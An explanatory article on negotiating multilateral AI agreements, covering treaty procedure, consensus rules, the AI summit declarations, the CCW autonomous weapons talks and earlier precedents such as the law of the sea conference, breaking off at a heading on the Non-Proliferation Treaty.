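# Negotiating multilateral agreements on AI: drafting, consensus and the part of states without technical capacity

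## How do states make an agreement, and what have they agreed on AI so far?

A multilateral agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which several states accept common rules or aims for how governments and companies build and use AI systems. Governments have met regularly since 2023 to discuss such agreements. As of December 2026, they have produced one binding treaty, developed through a European regional organisation, and several non-binding declarations. No worldwide treaty covers the most advanced systems.

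Agreements on AI are difficult to make partly because a treaty takes many steps, and a state can drop out at almost every one. They are also difficult because a handful of countries hold most of the expertise on advanced AI, while every state has the right to take part. Most of the rules for making treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, whatever its size or technical capacity.

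### From mandate to entry into force

A negotiation begins with a mandate, which is a decision to hold talks on a given subject. The UN General Assembly gave the mandate for the Vienna Convention in resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a mandate there, though any state can vote against it or stay away from the talks. Governments also need authority at home. In the European Union this applies even to texts without legal force. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, presented member states with the Commission's plan to discuss a declaration for an AI summit a month later.

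Once delegations meet, they adopt rules of procedure. These settle who chairs, which observers (states or organisations that take no part in decisions) may attend and, most importantly, how the conference will adopt its text. A state that dislikes the proposed rules can delay the start of substantive negotiations, and it has good reason to do so, because the adoption rule determines whether the others can later outvote it.

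A chair, a group of states or a smaller drafting group then writes a draft. Any delegation can propose changes or object, and nothing is final until the plenary, the formal meeting of all participating states, adopts the whole text.

Adoption is the decision that fixes a treaty's wording. By default, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, however, the default is two thirds of the states "present and voting", unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule. Under the usual UN rules an abstention does not count as a vote, so if 150 states attend and 30 abstain, 80 can adopt a text against the votes of 40. When states negotiate a treaty inside an international organisation, a representative organ, such as an assembly, usually adopts it by resolution, according to the UN Treaty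 Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*.

A state that is outvoted on a treaty's wording is not bound by the result, since adopting a text binds no one. Signing it usually doesn't bind a state either. Large treaties are normally subject to ratification, and signing such a treaty expresses willingness to continue the treaty process and qualifies the state to ratify, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. However, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Suppose a treaty capped training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A signatory that launched a training run far above the cap a week after signing would not yet be bound by the cap, but other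 states could argue that it had broken this interim duty.

A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. Each government decides alone whether to ratify, often after a vote in its parliament, and may never do so. If the treaty allows it, a state that did not sign can accede later with the same legal effect, which matters to governments that took no part in drafting the text. A state can also ratify with a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars reservations that the treaty prohibits or that are incompatible with its object and purpose.

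The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding on its parties. The negotiators choose the condition for this, usually a set number of ratifications. If they choose none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first, so any one of them can block the treaty. The Convention was adopted on 22 May 1969 but entered into force only on 27 January 1980. A companion treaty of 1986, on agreements with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN Treaty Collection compiled its guide. Such delays would be awkward for rules on AI, which changes within months. Article 25 partly addresses this by letting states agree to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

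Once a treaty enters into force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not complying. States that did not join have no obligations under it, with a narrow exception for rules that have separately become customary international law.

### Why most talks on security and the environment avoid the vote

Although the default is a two-thirds vote, states choose consensus in most negotiations on arms and the environment, meaning that a decision is made without a vote because no participating state formally objects. They do so largely because, under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so two thirds of a conference can adopt a text but cannot make the remaining third comply with it.

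How much this matters depends on the subject. A convention on recognizing documents, for example, is useful to whichever states join. A limit on a weapon or a pollutant achieves little if the main possessors or emitters stay outside, and it may leave the parties worse off than before, because they are bound and their rivals are not. Negotiators of such a limit therefore need those states to join. Under consensus, they find out whether they have those states' support while they can still change the text, rather than at ratification, as they would under a voting rule. Consensus also gives small states and great powers alike less reason to boycott the talks, because the others cannot outvote them.

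In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* (2024), however, Javadi makes a respectable case for a binding treaty even if fewer states join. He thinks a strong UN treaty on AI could meet the same fate as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, with the United States, China and many European states declining to sign. He would still prefer it to the alternatives he considers, because the parties could then work to bring in the rest. How much such a treaty could achieve depends on which states are missing. If it covers how governments use AI on their own populations, fifty parties are enough to protect the people of fifty countries. But a treaty limiting the training of the most advanced models would give its parties almost nothing to carry out if the few states whose companies train those models stayed out.

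### What the different instruments bind a state to do

Diplomats can also reduce what is at stake by choosing an instrument less demanding than a treaty. The four discussed most often for AI differ mainly in what a state must do after joining.

| Instrument | What a participating state owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Performance of its provisions, apart from valid reservations | Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) |
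| Framework convention with protocols | General duties under the convention; detailed duties only under the protocols it also joins | Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) |
| Political declaration | Nothing in law, though breaking it may cost a government some credibility | Rio Declaration (1992) |
| Dialogue | Attendance, for as long as the participants wish to continue | The talks on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 |

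A text's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. The word "declaration" often signals that states do not intend to create obligations, as the UN Treaty Collection explains, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty. A text is binding if the parties meant to bind themselves, and the verbs they used are the evidence of that intent.

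In a framework convention, states first accept general aims and a procedure, then negotiate specific duties in protocols. According to the UN guide, this method makes treaty-making simpler and faster, especially on the environment. However, a state can take credit for joining the convention without joining the protocol that would constrain it. Similarly, under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, a party that rejects an amendment remains bound by the old text unless the treaty provides otherwise. If an AI treaty contained a numerical threshold that needed revision every year or two, its parties could soon be bound by different thresholds.

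### What exists on AI in December 2026

The only binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention. The Council, an organisation of 46 states, adopted it on 17 May 2024, and non-European states may also join the treaty. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can exchange views, and a Scientific Panel to assess the evidence, but neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

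States have also issued declarations, most prominently at the AI summits. TIME reported that governments originally designed the series to coordinate action on threats from advanced AI. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration that heavily emphasized safety. The trade publication MeriTalk counted 28 signatories. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 58 signatories for Paris, while The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 61. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris, but both signed in New Delhi in February 2026, at the first summit in the series held in a developing country. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, describe the series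 as moving from safety to impact. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

Smaller groups of states also have their own texts. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories are partners in the Pax Silica initiative, and the declaration comes amid competition with China.

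The New Delhi text is the best example of how much drafters have to concede to get so many signatures. In the official version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short document, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". The signatories mostly "take note of" the summit's products, among them a charter on wider access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic usage, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. In the section on security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, but set no duties for developers. No clause obliges a government to pass a law, report anything or admit inspectors.

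The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration depends on the date and on whether organisations are counted. On the day of release, the French news agency AFP reported 86 countries, in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Other outlets gave 88, which includes the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), although some reports described all 88 as countries. A later copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026), has 87 states and the two organisations. By May 2026, the ministry's own list also included Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which made 90 states and the same two organisations. A host can keep adding names as governments send them because a declaration has no ratification or entry into force.

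Reports differ on why India released the declaration on Saturday 21 February, a day later than planned. According to AFP, the Indian government said it wanted as many signatories as possible. On the Friday, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had spoken of more than 70 and hoped to pass 80, according to another AFP report, carried by Arab News as *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The Spanish agency EFE, relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (2026), instead attributed the delay to disputes over drafting. It reported that twelve countries were refusing to sign, and that they and the United States came back once the final text described its guidelines as voluntary and non-binding.

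The drafts contradict the central point of that version, that "voluntary" was inserted overnight to win governments over. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper of 10 February, already contains all ten uses of the word and matches the final text except for small corrections of language. The same is true of the text that the Council sent to delegations on 13 February as the one the Commission would endorse. On the Friday, the European Commission announced its support in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). Some governments may well still have hesitated until Saturday.

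If negotiators softened the text to gain signatures, they did so before the paper of 10 February, which is labelled "revised" and so had at least one earlier version. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the Trusted AI Commons began as an "AI Safety Commons" and that outside pressure appears to have weakened certain provisions. DGA is a consultancy and hedges the claim, so this is weak evidence, but the conduct of the United States is consistent with it. Washington had stayed out of the Paris statement, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. In New Delhi the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit on the Friday that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A day later his country's name was on the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may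 support cooperation as long as it is voluntary. That is probably right, as the United States seems to have joined because the declaration asked for nothing it objected to, not because the wording changed its position.

Opinions differ on whether such a text is worth having. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the breadth of support, and the American signature in particular, was a sign that the declaration did not protect the public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought that having any commitments mattered, and wanted countries to build binding ones on them. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) makes a similar argument and looks to the UN dialogue for the accountability mechanisms that the New Delhi summit left out. Russell's route is possible, since the states that agreed to protect the ozone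 layer also began with general aims. But the summits have so far moved the other way, with roughly three times as many signatories in 2026 as in 2023 but less emphasis on safety.

### States without technical capacity

Bhutan, the Gambia and Suriname are on the New Delhi list alongside the United States and China, and their signatures have the same legal weight. At a treaty conference, their votes or objections would too. No rule requires a delegate to understand how a model is trained. A delegate does need "full powers", a document from the government authorising him or her to act, though some office-holders, such as foreign ministers, do not.

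A state lacks technical capacity if it cannot itself collect or analyse the evidence a treaty relies on, so whether a state has this capacity depends on the treaty. A country may have excellent seismologists who can detect nuclear tests, but no one who could tell from a data centre's records what its chips were computing. Under an agreement on advanced AI, a large majority of states would probably lack technical capacity, including some wealthy ones.

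A state without technical capacity has trouble influencing the text before it is adopted. Its delegate can block or amend a clause only if someone can explain what the clause would do. If a draft offers a choice between two thresholds of training compute, one ten times the other, the delegate has to know which companies each would cover, and whether that will still be true when the treaty enters into force. A few weeks of good advice from a neighbouring country's experts or a university may be enough.

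Judging compliance is a separate problem from negotiating a treaty, and it lasts for as long as the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention allows parties to suspend or terminate a treaty in response to a serious breach, but a government that cannot tell whether a breach has occurred must either take another state's word for it or do nothing. Borrowed advisers are of little use here unless they also have continuing access to evidence from inside other countries' facilities. A state whose skilled diplomats shaped half the articles might still have no means of knowing whether anyone obeys them, while a state that joined late and had no part in the drafting might receive the same inspection reports as everyone else. No state has yet had to judge compliance with the AI summit declarations, because they contain no obligation specific enough to check.

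## What does consensus require, and what does it do to a text?

Consensus, the absence of any formal objection, is a looser rule than unanimity, which requires every state to say yes. Under consensus, a delegate who dislikes a proposal can stay silent or leave the room without blocking it. Under the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), consensus exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a small state whose only delegate is at another meeting has in effect agreed.

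Many states are absent when decisions are made. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, lists 85 of the convention's 128 parties as participants. Those 85 set the dates of the final expert talks on autonomous weapons without needing the agreement of the rest.

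To block a decision, a state's delegate has to object in front of everyone else and usually give reasons. Other governments may remember the objection the next time that state needs something from them. Many governments with mild reservations therefore choose not to object, which is largely why consensus can work among a hundred or more states. Objecting is much riskier for a country that depends on the others for aid or trade than it is for Russia or the United States.

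### How a chair tests for consensus

Chairs try not to put a text to the plenary until they know whether delegations will accept it. They first speak to delegations in private, starting with the likely objectors, and ask whether each could accept a given wording even if it would prefer another. In 2023, participants in the expert talks on autonomous weapons were still asking one another "Can you live with it?" after midnight. Too many could not, and the group ended up "deleting almost everything from the report", as a Pakistani delegate recalled at a later session, automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

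While delegations disagree about wording, the chair keeps the alternatives in square brackets. A draft AI treaty might read, "Parties [shall] [should] report training runs above [10²⁵] [10²⁶] FLOP." The brackets allow four versions of the clause, from a binding duty that covers many companies to a recommendation that covers few. They also show where a trade is possible. A government that cares most about a binding duty might accept the higher threshold in return for "shall", while a government with several AI companies might accept "shall" if most of them fall below the threshold.

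Chairs protect such trades with the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Either government can take back its concession if the other doesn't deliver, so both can risk making one early. The law of the sea conference also treated its subject as a package. But the rule keeps every settled paragraph open until the end, so a delegation can return to one on the last night, when the others are tired and have the most to lose.

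The formal decision takes seconds. The chair presents the proposal, waits, announces that there is no objection and brings down the gavel. For smaller matters, a chair can use a written silence procedure, circulating a proposal with a deadline and treating it as accepted if nobody objects in time. The CCW's parties chose the chair of their 2025 meeting this way, after three regional groups reported that they could not find a candidate.

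### How likely is a block?

Suppose that each of the CCW's 128 parties had a 1 per cent chance of blocking a decision, independently of the others. The chance that none of them blocked it would be 0.99 to the power 128, or about 28 per cent, so the decision would fail almost three times out of four. Two such decisions in a row would both pass less than 8 per cent of the time, which is one reason for a chair to seek a single decision on a whole text.

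In practice, states' decisions to object depend on one another. Members of the European Union and of the Non-Aligned Movement coordinate their positions. A delegation that expects another to object can stay quiet and let it take the blame, and some delegations that would never object alone may do so if others do too. The chair also keeps rewriting the text to satisfy likely objectors, so the chance that a state blocks it depends on how much the chair has already removed.

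The states most willing to block a text are those whose own programmes it would restrict. Suppose that 126 of the 128 parties would never block a text and that the other two each had an even chance of doing so. The outcome would then depend only on those two. The text would survive 25 per cent of the time if they decided independently, and 50 per cent of the time if they always acted together.

This suggests that a hundred states without technical capacity could join the talks on an AI agreement without making a block much more likely, provided they had no strong reason to object. They might find one, however, because a government with no AI companies to protect can still hold up a text to obtain money or access to technology.

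### Whom does the rule favour?

Consensus keeps in the talks the states whose conduct an agreement needs to change. It also protects small states from a majority that would impose burdensome duties on them. When states do agree on a text, no government can dismiss it as the other side's work.

Consensus mostly disadvantages states that want a new rule. Where no rule exists, opponents of one get their way every year that the talks fail, and one determined government can stop all the others. Panama complained during the autonomous weapons talks in 2024 that the process could not give preference to "one very small group of states", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty. Vague wording is often the easiest way to remove an objection, because each side can read it as it likes.

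A rule that gives every state the same power to block need not help weak states, Richard Steinberg, an American law professor, argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), a study of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). He found that members launched rounds of trade talks more or less in the spirit of the rules, with mandates broad enough to give everyone a reason to join. But they closed those rounds under pressure from the United States and the European Community, which had the largest markets and dominated the agenda.

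Steinberg's clearest case is the end of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994. The United States and the European Community combined the results into a single package, joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost the access to their markets that the old agreement guaranteed. Governments that disliked parts of it, such as the rules on intellectual property, therefore accepted all of it, and the decision was recorded as consensus. Steinberg called the arrangement "organized hypocrisy". In his account, powerful states kept the consensus rule because they learned from the debates what the others would tolerate, and because the appearance of equality made the results easier to defend.

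In trade talks, the strongest members wanted an agreement and had the means to push others into it, whereas in arms control the strongest states often want no agreement and can block one by objecting. Talks on advanced AI could follow either pattern. If the United States and China wanted a treaty, they might make access to chips or models depend on joining it, and a consensus among 190 states would then be little evidence of what most of them preferred.

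### The autonomous weapons talks up to September 2026

The CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems are the best test available because they concern AI, include the main military powers and have left a detailed public record. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. The CCW is a 1980 framework convention with five protocols, each on a type of weapon, the latest adopted in 2003.

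The states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2021 their group of governmental experts could not agree on a substantive report, so the Belgian chair issued the draft as a summary under his own responsibility. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes the failure largely to Russia and a few other states, particularly India and Cuba. That December the Sixth Review Conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures", a mandate that Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) called vague.

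In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more precise task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the UN's final report of 2025. An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted either could accept this wording. The parties also required the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", so any one of them could later block the result.

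The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a rolling text at the group's second session of 2024, combining ideas that states had already put forward. Delegations then worked from it for most of the group's 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and in many informal consultations. In den Bosch later said the text had moved delegations from political positions to legal and military detail. For the March 2026 session, he planned to skip the general debate, take comments on each box of text and then concentrate on the disagreements, according to Reaching Critical Will's account of a January consultation. He urged delegations not to bring new ideas.

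One key phrase in the draft was "context appropriate human judgment and control". *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters interview with In den Bosch published in The Straits Times, describes this as a way to make autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war. Governments could agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what it required. Russia, for example, accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

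Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared in a working paper that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text (United Nations, 2025). By the end of the March session the number had passed 70, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. By September it had reached 76, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority. Under Article 8, a majority of parties can bring about a negotiating conference, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out. Inside the expert group, however, the added support gave these states no more power.

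Belgium saw the danger in March. Its delegate warned against a spree of deletions in the name of consensus, and suggested a report that would preserve the rolling text without asking each delegation to endorse every word. In September much of what Belgium feared happened. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed the references to:

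- the design and development of weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- international law in general, leaving only international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave the other governments a similar account days later. It complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute. The rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed made this possible, because even a paragraph that had been worked on for three years could still be changed or deleted.

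The agreed wording left some disagreements unresolved. On the last day, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding that its description of an autonomous weapon depended on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. Türkiye's delegate then said the country was ready to join the consensus on certain understandings, which a United Nations transcript records. Türkiye took "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already had. It also maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, whereas Austria accepted the same paragraphs because it wanted them to become such a treaty.

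The chair then proposed to "stop the clock" and told delegates to return at 7:30 p.m. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially missing it. It probably explains why the report is officially dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The report still contained more than any the group had produced before. It describes the weapons, requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and lists measures to reduce risks. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory committee, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group also recommended that the coming Review Conference decide, by consensus, how the work should continue.

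### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

At the preparatory committee, governments read the same report as support for opposite next steps. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and that the parties should now negotiate a protocol. Russia also welcomed the report but saw no case for new restrictions and wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

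In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, they proposed three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, offered a slower version with 15 days of negotiation in each of two years.

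Six days later, the General Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). In December 2024 the full Assembly had approved an earlier resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), and neither Israel nor the United States voted against it. The earlier resolution asked for less, as it arranged a meeting in New York, so the difference between the votes may not reflect a change in opinion. Neither vote affected any party's power to block a decision in Geneva.

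The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran some hours over, ending early on Saturday 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The parties settled on "elaborate", which the Associated Press quotes in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak has "develop", probably because it relied on a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

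| Mandate | Task for the experts | Result and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in November 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Report to the 2026 Review Conference, without prejudging the instrument's nature |
| Proposed by seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate a new protocol over 25 days | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Proposed by Schialer, October 2026 | Negotiate for 15 days in each of two years | "Draft protocol" by 2028 |
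| Adopted in November 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument, alongside other possible measures | Recommendation in 2028 on its legal form, which may or may not be a protocol |

A UN mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted one. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's experts have to produce an "instrument". According to the Turkish news site Anews, its subject is how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, and this scope suits them because an instrument on applying the law need not prohibit anything new.

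### Consensus on the procedure as well

The CCW's parties also settle their procedure by consensus, so a state can block agreement on procedure before they discuss the substance. When the parties came to confirm the rules of procedure at the 2023 annual meeting, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups. It argued that observers should speak only in informal mode, according to Varella and Acheson (2023) in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*. A year later Russia agreed to confirm the rules only with restrictions on observers, so the parties held the meeting informally instead, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

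In 2025 the parties cut the annual meeting to one day, without a general debate, as a condition of finding a chair. Disagreements over procedure prevented the Review Conference from formally reviewing the convention and its protocols, which is its purpose. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also complained that states had excluded observers from many of the discussions. Excluding observers matters little to a large foreign ministry with its own lawyers and engineers, but a small delegation may lose the only people present who could explain what a clause would do.

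### Progress or failure?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate of November 2026 a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Anews quotes her as saying that the way to such a treaty was "still open; it's not closed". Thöni was also pleased that, after more than ten years of discussions, the parties had agreed to work on an actual instrument. The successive mandates give some support to their view. The experts had to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. Russia, which had asked for further discussions, accepted a mandate to produce an instrument by a set date.

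The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Their case is stronger on the wording, because the operative task contains neither "negotiate" nor "protocol", the two words that would have committed the parties to treaty-making. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. A two-thirds majority of all 128 parties would require 86 votes. Those countries could supply that many only if about nine in ten of them were parties.

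A vote would probably have produced a better mandate, but Russia and the United States would probably not have ratified the resulting protocol on autonomous weapons, which would lose much of its purpose without them. Consensus kept both governments in the talks and let them set the terms for staying. In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might pursue a separate treaty elsewhere if there was no agreement. The experts have until 2028 to recommend a legal form for the instrument, and the governments that refused the word "negotiate" can also refuse "protocol" then.

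## Why do a few delegations write the text, and when do the others accept it?

The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, any of which may disagree about a clause, while ten delegations form only 45. If each of the 193 speaks for three minutes about a paragraph, one round of statements takes more than nine and a half hours, or over three standard UN meetings. Ten delegations can finish a round in half an hour and start discussing what they heard.

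The difficulty is smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because states coordinate in blocs and many have no strong view on most clauses. But a full hall is a bad place to draft text, even if only thirty delegations want to speak. Delegates in the hall speak for the record, and one who offers a concession in public cannot easily withdraw it if the other side offers nothing in return. In a small room, a delegate can try out a compromise without committing their government to it.

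So in almost every large negotiation, a few people write the text and eventually have to present it to a plenary in which most states did not help draft it.

### How drafting groups work

The plenary or its chair sets up a contact group to deal with one disputed subject. The group is usually open to any delegation. It has one facilitator or, often, two, one from a developed and one from a developing country, named by the plenary or its chair. The facilitators keep the draft, go through it line by line, delete brackets where nobody objects and report the remaining disagreements to the plenary. If the text is too long, they split the work among smaller drafting groups.

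At the Copenhagen climate conference, one contact group created nine drafting groups in an afternoon, on subjects from finance to forests, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). All nine were open to everyone, but a delegation of three people could not cover all nine. A plenary can also close a drafting group to observers, as the Council of Europe's committee did for its AI treaty.

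"Friends of the chair" are delegations that the chair invites, commonly between ten and thirty. The chair usually picks the main opponents and at least one member of each regional bloc, then writes the compromise or asks a trusted delegate to write it. The compromise goes to the plenary as the chair's proposal. Other states may suspect that the chair left them out deliberately. One remedy is to let the blocs choose their own representatives, as the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, demanded at Copenhagen.

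Some expert groups appoint themselves. A respected diplomat invites colleagues and controls the draft. The colleagues typically take part as individuals, so that nothing they say commits their governments. Such a group has no official standing, and its draft reaches the plenary only if a delegation submits it or a chair borrows from it.

A chair can also write a single negotiating text alone after hearing the delegations. The text goes out under the chair's name and commits nobody. But once it has replaced the rival drafts that states were defending, a state that dislikes a clause has to persuade others to change it, and if the state fails, the clause stays.

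Two powerful governments may instead negotiate a draft between themselves, show it to their allies and submit it as their own proposal. They then decide which amendments to accept. A first draft of an AI agreement by the United States and China would fit this pattern.

### The law of the sea: a text written by the chairs

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, used several of these methods. About 150 states had to agree on the width of territorial waters, passage through straits, fishing, pollution and deep seabed mining. A preparatory committee had held six sessions between 1971 and 1973 (Final Act, United Nations 1982) but had not produced an agreed draft.

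In 1974 the delegates to the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea attached a "gentleman's agreement" to their rules of procedure, committing them to make every effort to reach consensus on substance and not to vote until they had exhausted those efforts. This suited the maritime powers, because the developing countries could easily have outvoted them, and it suited the developing countries, because they needed the maritime powers to ratify the treaty. But the conference could still vote as a last resort, so a delegation that held out too long risked losing.

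The first long session, in Caracas in 1974, ended with a compilation of alternative provisions. At the next, in Geneva in the spring of 1975, delegates spent much of their time in informal groups. Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister and lawyer, ran the best-known group and invited leading delegates to work through draft articles with him. Delegates were more practical in these groups than in the committees, though some whom Evensen had not invited resented his group.

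After six weeks of deadlock in Geneva, delegations asked the chairs of the three main committees to prepare a single text that reflected, as far as possible, all the views expressed, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. The United Nations (1975) issued the result in three parts, one from each chair. Evensen's group, the Group of 77 and a group of landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states had all sent the chairs drafts. Evensen's draft strongly influenced the rules for the exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which a coastal state controls fishing and minerals. But his articles reached the conference as part of a text the delegations had requested, and those he had left out of his group could try to amend any article.

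The chairs' text, revised several times between 1976 and 1981, became the convention. Lake had thought it unrealistic to say that the session had much improved the prospects of a convention, though it at least gave delegates a draft to take home.

The delegations also took back some control over the drafting. In 1978 they decided that nobody could revise the text on their own initiative. A change had to come out of the negotiations and have enough support in the plenary to improve the chances of consensus. Specialised groups worked on the hardest subjects and reported back. On 24 August 1979, the plenary heard from the three main committees, the drafting committee, a negotiating group and two groups of legal experts, one of them on the treaty's final clauses (United Nations, 1979).

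The conference treated these subjects as a package deal. In a United Nations memorandum on the combined text of 1977, the conference's president pointed to the "indispensable elements" of the deal that still needed intensive negotiation. Coastal states would get their 200-mile zones, naval powers would get passage through straits, and developing countries would get an international authority to manage seabed mining. The drafters allowed almost no reservations, so that no state could accept the parts it liked and refuse the rest.

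Agreement on the package broke down over mining. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, wanted to renegotiate that chapter. According to the United Nations record of the debate, the sponsors of one late amendment wanted revisions to the mining system to enter into force only if every party ratified them, and objected to letting two thirds of the parties decide. They had drawn on proposals from a group of eleven states but considered those inadequate on this point.

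On 30 April 1982, the conference voted at the request of the United States and adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Türkiye, the United States and Venezuela voted against, and the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained. After eight years of patient procedure, the conference had failed to win over several of the states best able to mine the seabed. The convention entered into force only in November 1994, after a further agreement changed the mining rules to meet many of their objections. Most industrialised countries then joined, but the United States did not.

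### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a text written by two powers

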